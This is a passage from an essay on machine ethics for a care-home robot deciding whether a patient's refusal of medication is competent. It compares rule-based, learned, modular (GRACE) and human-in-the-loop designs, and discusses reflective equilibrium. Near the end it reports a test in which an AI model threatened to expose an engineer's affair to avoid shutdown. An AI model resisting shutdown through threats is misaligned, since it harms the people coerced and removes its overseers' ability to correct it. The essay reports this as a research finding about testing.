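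Some checks can be automatic. The method in *Draft-and-Prune* (2026) produces several translations and discards any that are contradictory or leave the answer ambiguous. This would not catch the missing question mark, because the wrong translation is consistent. Newer language models will probably make fewer such mistakes, but somebody still has to find the rest. *CPUNeSy* recommends showing users the original evidence and what did the checking, and requiring expert review of decisions that affect patients. A care home could also have the robot turn each formula back into an ordinary sentence and show it beside the nurse's note, so that she could correct mistakes without learning logic.

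### Learned judgement within limits

Alternatively, designers could let a language model judge whether the refusal is competent and give it a few rules it may not break, much as Anthropic does in its constitution for Claude. Margaret's robot might have rules against threatening patients or hiding medicine without a doctor's written order. The model reads in her notes that she fell on Tuesday after standing up too quickly. It judges that she has a good reason to avoid feeling dizzy, and that mistaking the robot for Peter has little to do with whether she understands the tablet. It concludes that her refusal is competent, leaves the tablet, and records its reasons.

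The committee's definition of a competent refusal didn't mention falls, so the model has taken into account something that the definition would have missed. But nobody in particular decided that a recent fall makes dizziness a good reason to refuse. That judgement came from the model's training text and the way its developers trained it. A single mistake could look reasonable, so people would have to check many cases. For example, they could rewrite Margaret's broken sentences in fluent English and see whether the robot became more likely to call her refusal competent. This would be a sensible test because some models have rated sentences as morally worse when they contained grammatical errors.

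*Reflect* (2026) describes a way to make a model state its reasons. The model drafts an answer, assesses it in ordinary language against each of a set of principles, and then criticises and revises it. This requires no extra training data, and the paper reports that it substantially improved how well models such as GPT-4 followed the principles. However, the same model writes and assesses the answer, so if it doesn't classify hiding a tablet in yoghurt as deception, it may approve its own mistake. Brophy (2025), in *Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment*, warns that models' explanations are confabulations produced after the fact. A written reason still gives Margaret's daughter something to dispute, even if it is poor evidence of what caused the verdict.

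*Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE* (Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues, 2026) proposes putting the limits in a separate part of the machine. In GRACE, a moral module uses explicit reasons to work out which kinds of action are permissible. The AI system chooses among these according to its goals, and a guard blocks any action that isn't permissible. This separates morality from the pursuit of goals, whereas Kim and colleagues separate values from facts. In GRACE, stronger reasons can also override weaker ones. This helps with a problem McDonald took from Thomas Powers, who doubted that machines could compute with Kantian principles that hold generally but allow exceptions.

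Jahn and colleagues illustrate GRACE with an imaginary AI therapist whose rules are to protect private information and follow patients' wishes. A patient writes that he is going to the park and will hurt himself. The privacy rule stops the therapist from telling anyone where he is, so it does nothing. A human "moral advisor" then tells the system that it should have reported the danger, and why. The moral module adds a rule to report foreseeable harm and ranks it above privacy.

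Next, a patient sends the same message but asks the therapist not to intervene. The rule about harm conflicts with the rule about wishes, and nobody has ranked them. GRACE treats both actions as permissible and leaves the choice to the AI system, which might consider how likely the patient is to hurt himself and whether an intervention would work. Margaret's robot would be in the same position if nobody had ranked her wishes against her health. The contested case would be left to the learned system, whose reasoning is harder to inspect than the explicit rules that settle the cases somebody had foreseen. Jahn and colleagues mention two proof-of-concept implementations but have not yet evaluated the full design.

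### Calling a nurse

The robot could also leave the mixed judgements to a person. It might tell the nurse on duty, "Margaret refused her tablet at ten past eight. She said it makes her dizzy. She knew what it was for. At eight o'clock she called me Peter." The nurse sits down with Margaret, decides Margaret understands well enough, and asks the doctor about a different tablet. The nurse has made the value judgement, and anyone who disagrees can ask her why. If the nurse is unsure, she can talk to the doctor or to Margaret's daughter.

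But somebody has to decide when the robot should call. If it calls about every refusal in a home with sixty residents, the nurse may start approving whatever it suggests. If it calls only when a resident might not be competent to refuse, it is already judging competence. A doctor could instead list the medicines for which it must always call. The robot would then check a fact, whether the medicine is on the list, and the doctor would be responsible for the list.

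*Logic Programming and Machine Ethics* (2020), a survey, describes a proposal that machines should stop and ask people for guidance when their automated reasoning fails. This is sensible, but the reasoning often doesn't fail when a machine makes a moral mistake. For example, a robot that had lost the question mark from the nurse's note would finish its proof and would not call her.

Waiting for an answer has consequences too. If the nurse is busy with an emergency, Margaret goes without her tablet, which probably does little harm, but the same delay could be dangerous for a resident who needs insulin. The robot needs a rule for what to do when nobody comes, and that rule will also contain a value judgement.

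| Design | Where the value judgement enters | Who made it | How a mistake would show | What happens when people disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts only | The principles, and any cut-off for whose refusals count | The designers | Factual mistakes show in the record, but a bad cut-off may not | The robot applies its principles anyway |
| Published definitions | The wording of each definition | The committee | Somebody can point to the faulty sentence | The robot keeps to the wording until the committee changes it |
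| Learned judgement within limits | The model's training, its verdicts and the limits | The developers chose the training and limits, but nobody made each judgement | Mainly through tests on many cases | The model gives a verdict and its reasons |
| Calling a nurse | The nurse's decision, and the rule for when to call | The nurse, and whoever wrote the rule | Her colleagues can question her, unless the robot never called | She can consult other people while the patient waits |

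### Letting principles and cases correct each other

Whichever design the care home chose, people would have to correct it when it gave wrong answers. Suppose the man who refuses his tablets because it's Tuesday does so every week. The nurses are sure that he doesn't understand what he is refusing, but he is competent by the committee's definition. The committee could add to the definition that a patient's reason must have something to do with the medicine. The nurses' judgments may need correcting too. A nurse who reads the definition might realise that she hides tablets from patients who shout at her but not from polite ones who understand no more. This mutual correction is Rawls's method of reflective equilibrium.

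R. M. Hare and Richard Brandt both objected that people may only be organising the prejudices they started with. If every nurse in the home hides tablets, the committee could reach a perfect fit by deleting "deception" from its definition of coercion. Brophy gives the usual reply, which is that people should first discard judgements they made in haste or out of self-interest. They should then test the rest against *background theories*, such as findings from psychology, whose support doesn't depend on the moral judgements in question. This broader method is called *wide* reflective equilibrium.

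Independent evidence can help people discover a bias. If a study found that dementia patients who refuse tablets usually have side effects, nurses would have less excuse for treating refusals as symptoms of dementia. But no study could show whether deceiving Margaret wrongs her if she never finds out. Wide reflective equilibrium gives people more ways to discover a bias, but doesn't guarantee that they will.

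Brophy argues that the training of language models already resembles reflective equilibrium. The raw text a model learns from contains people's unfiltered moral reactions, and human evaluators' rankings of its answers are more considered judgements. The model's resulting behaviour corresponds to moral principles, and a written constitution partly serves as a background theory. He concedes that the comparison is imperfect. The developers supply the constitution, so it lacks independent support, and it often stays fixed when cases count against it. The developers, not the model, do any real reflecting. *The relationship between professional and general ethics in generative AI* (2026) adds that optimisation is not reflective equilibrium, because it looks for the best solution to a specified objective, while people in reflective equilibrium can revise their principles.

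GRACE implements part of the method, since the moral advisor's verdicts on cases can change the rules. But the advisor always has the final say, so a good rule cannot overturn a biased verdict. Brophy suggests ways to get closer to the full method, which he describes as preliminary. A model could regularly reconsider its earlier judgements in light of new cases, or several models with different moral outlooks could debate a case. But if those models had learned from much the same text, their agreement would be weak evidence that they were right.

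Brophy also wants people to assess both how developers align a model and what the model does. He cites a 2025 test in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, which usually behaved well, threatened to reveal a fictional engineer's affair to avoid being shut down. This shows that good answers in ordinary conditions are not enough. But testers found the problem by observing the model's behaviour in a test designed to provoke it, so even a developer with an excellent process would need such tests.

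Kim and colleagues would resist part of this proposal. Brophy thinks that imposing fixed rules on a language model encourages it to follow them literally while missing their purpose, and he would accept a hybrid only if people could revise the rules. Kim and colleagues could let a committee revise its definition of a competent refusal, but not the principles themselves. If the nurses, relatives and residents all reflected carefully and still approved of hiding a tablet when the autonomy principle forbade it, Kim and colleagues would keep the principle, while Brophy would ask whether it needed revising.
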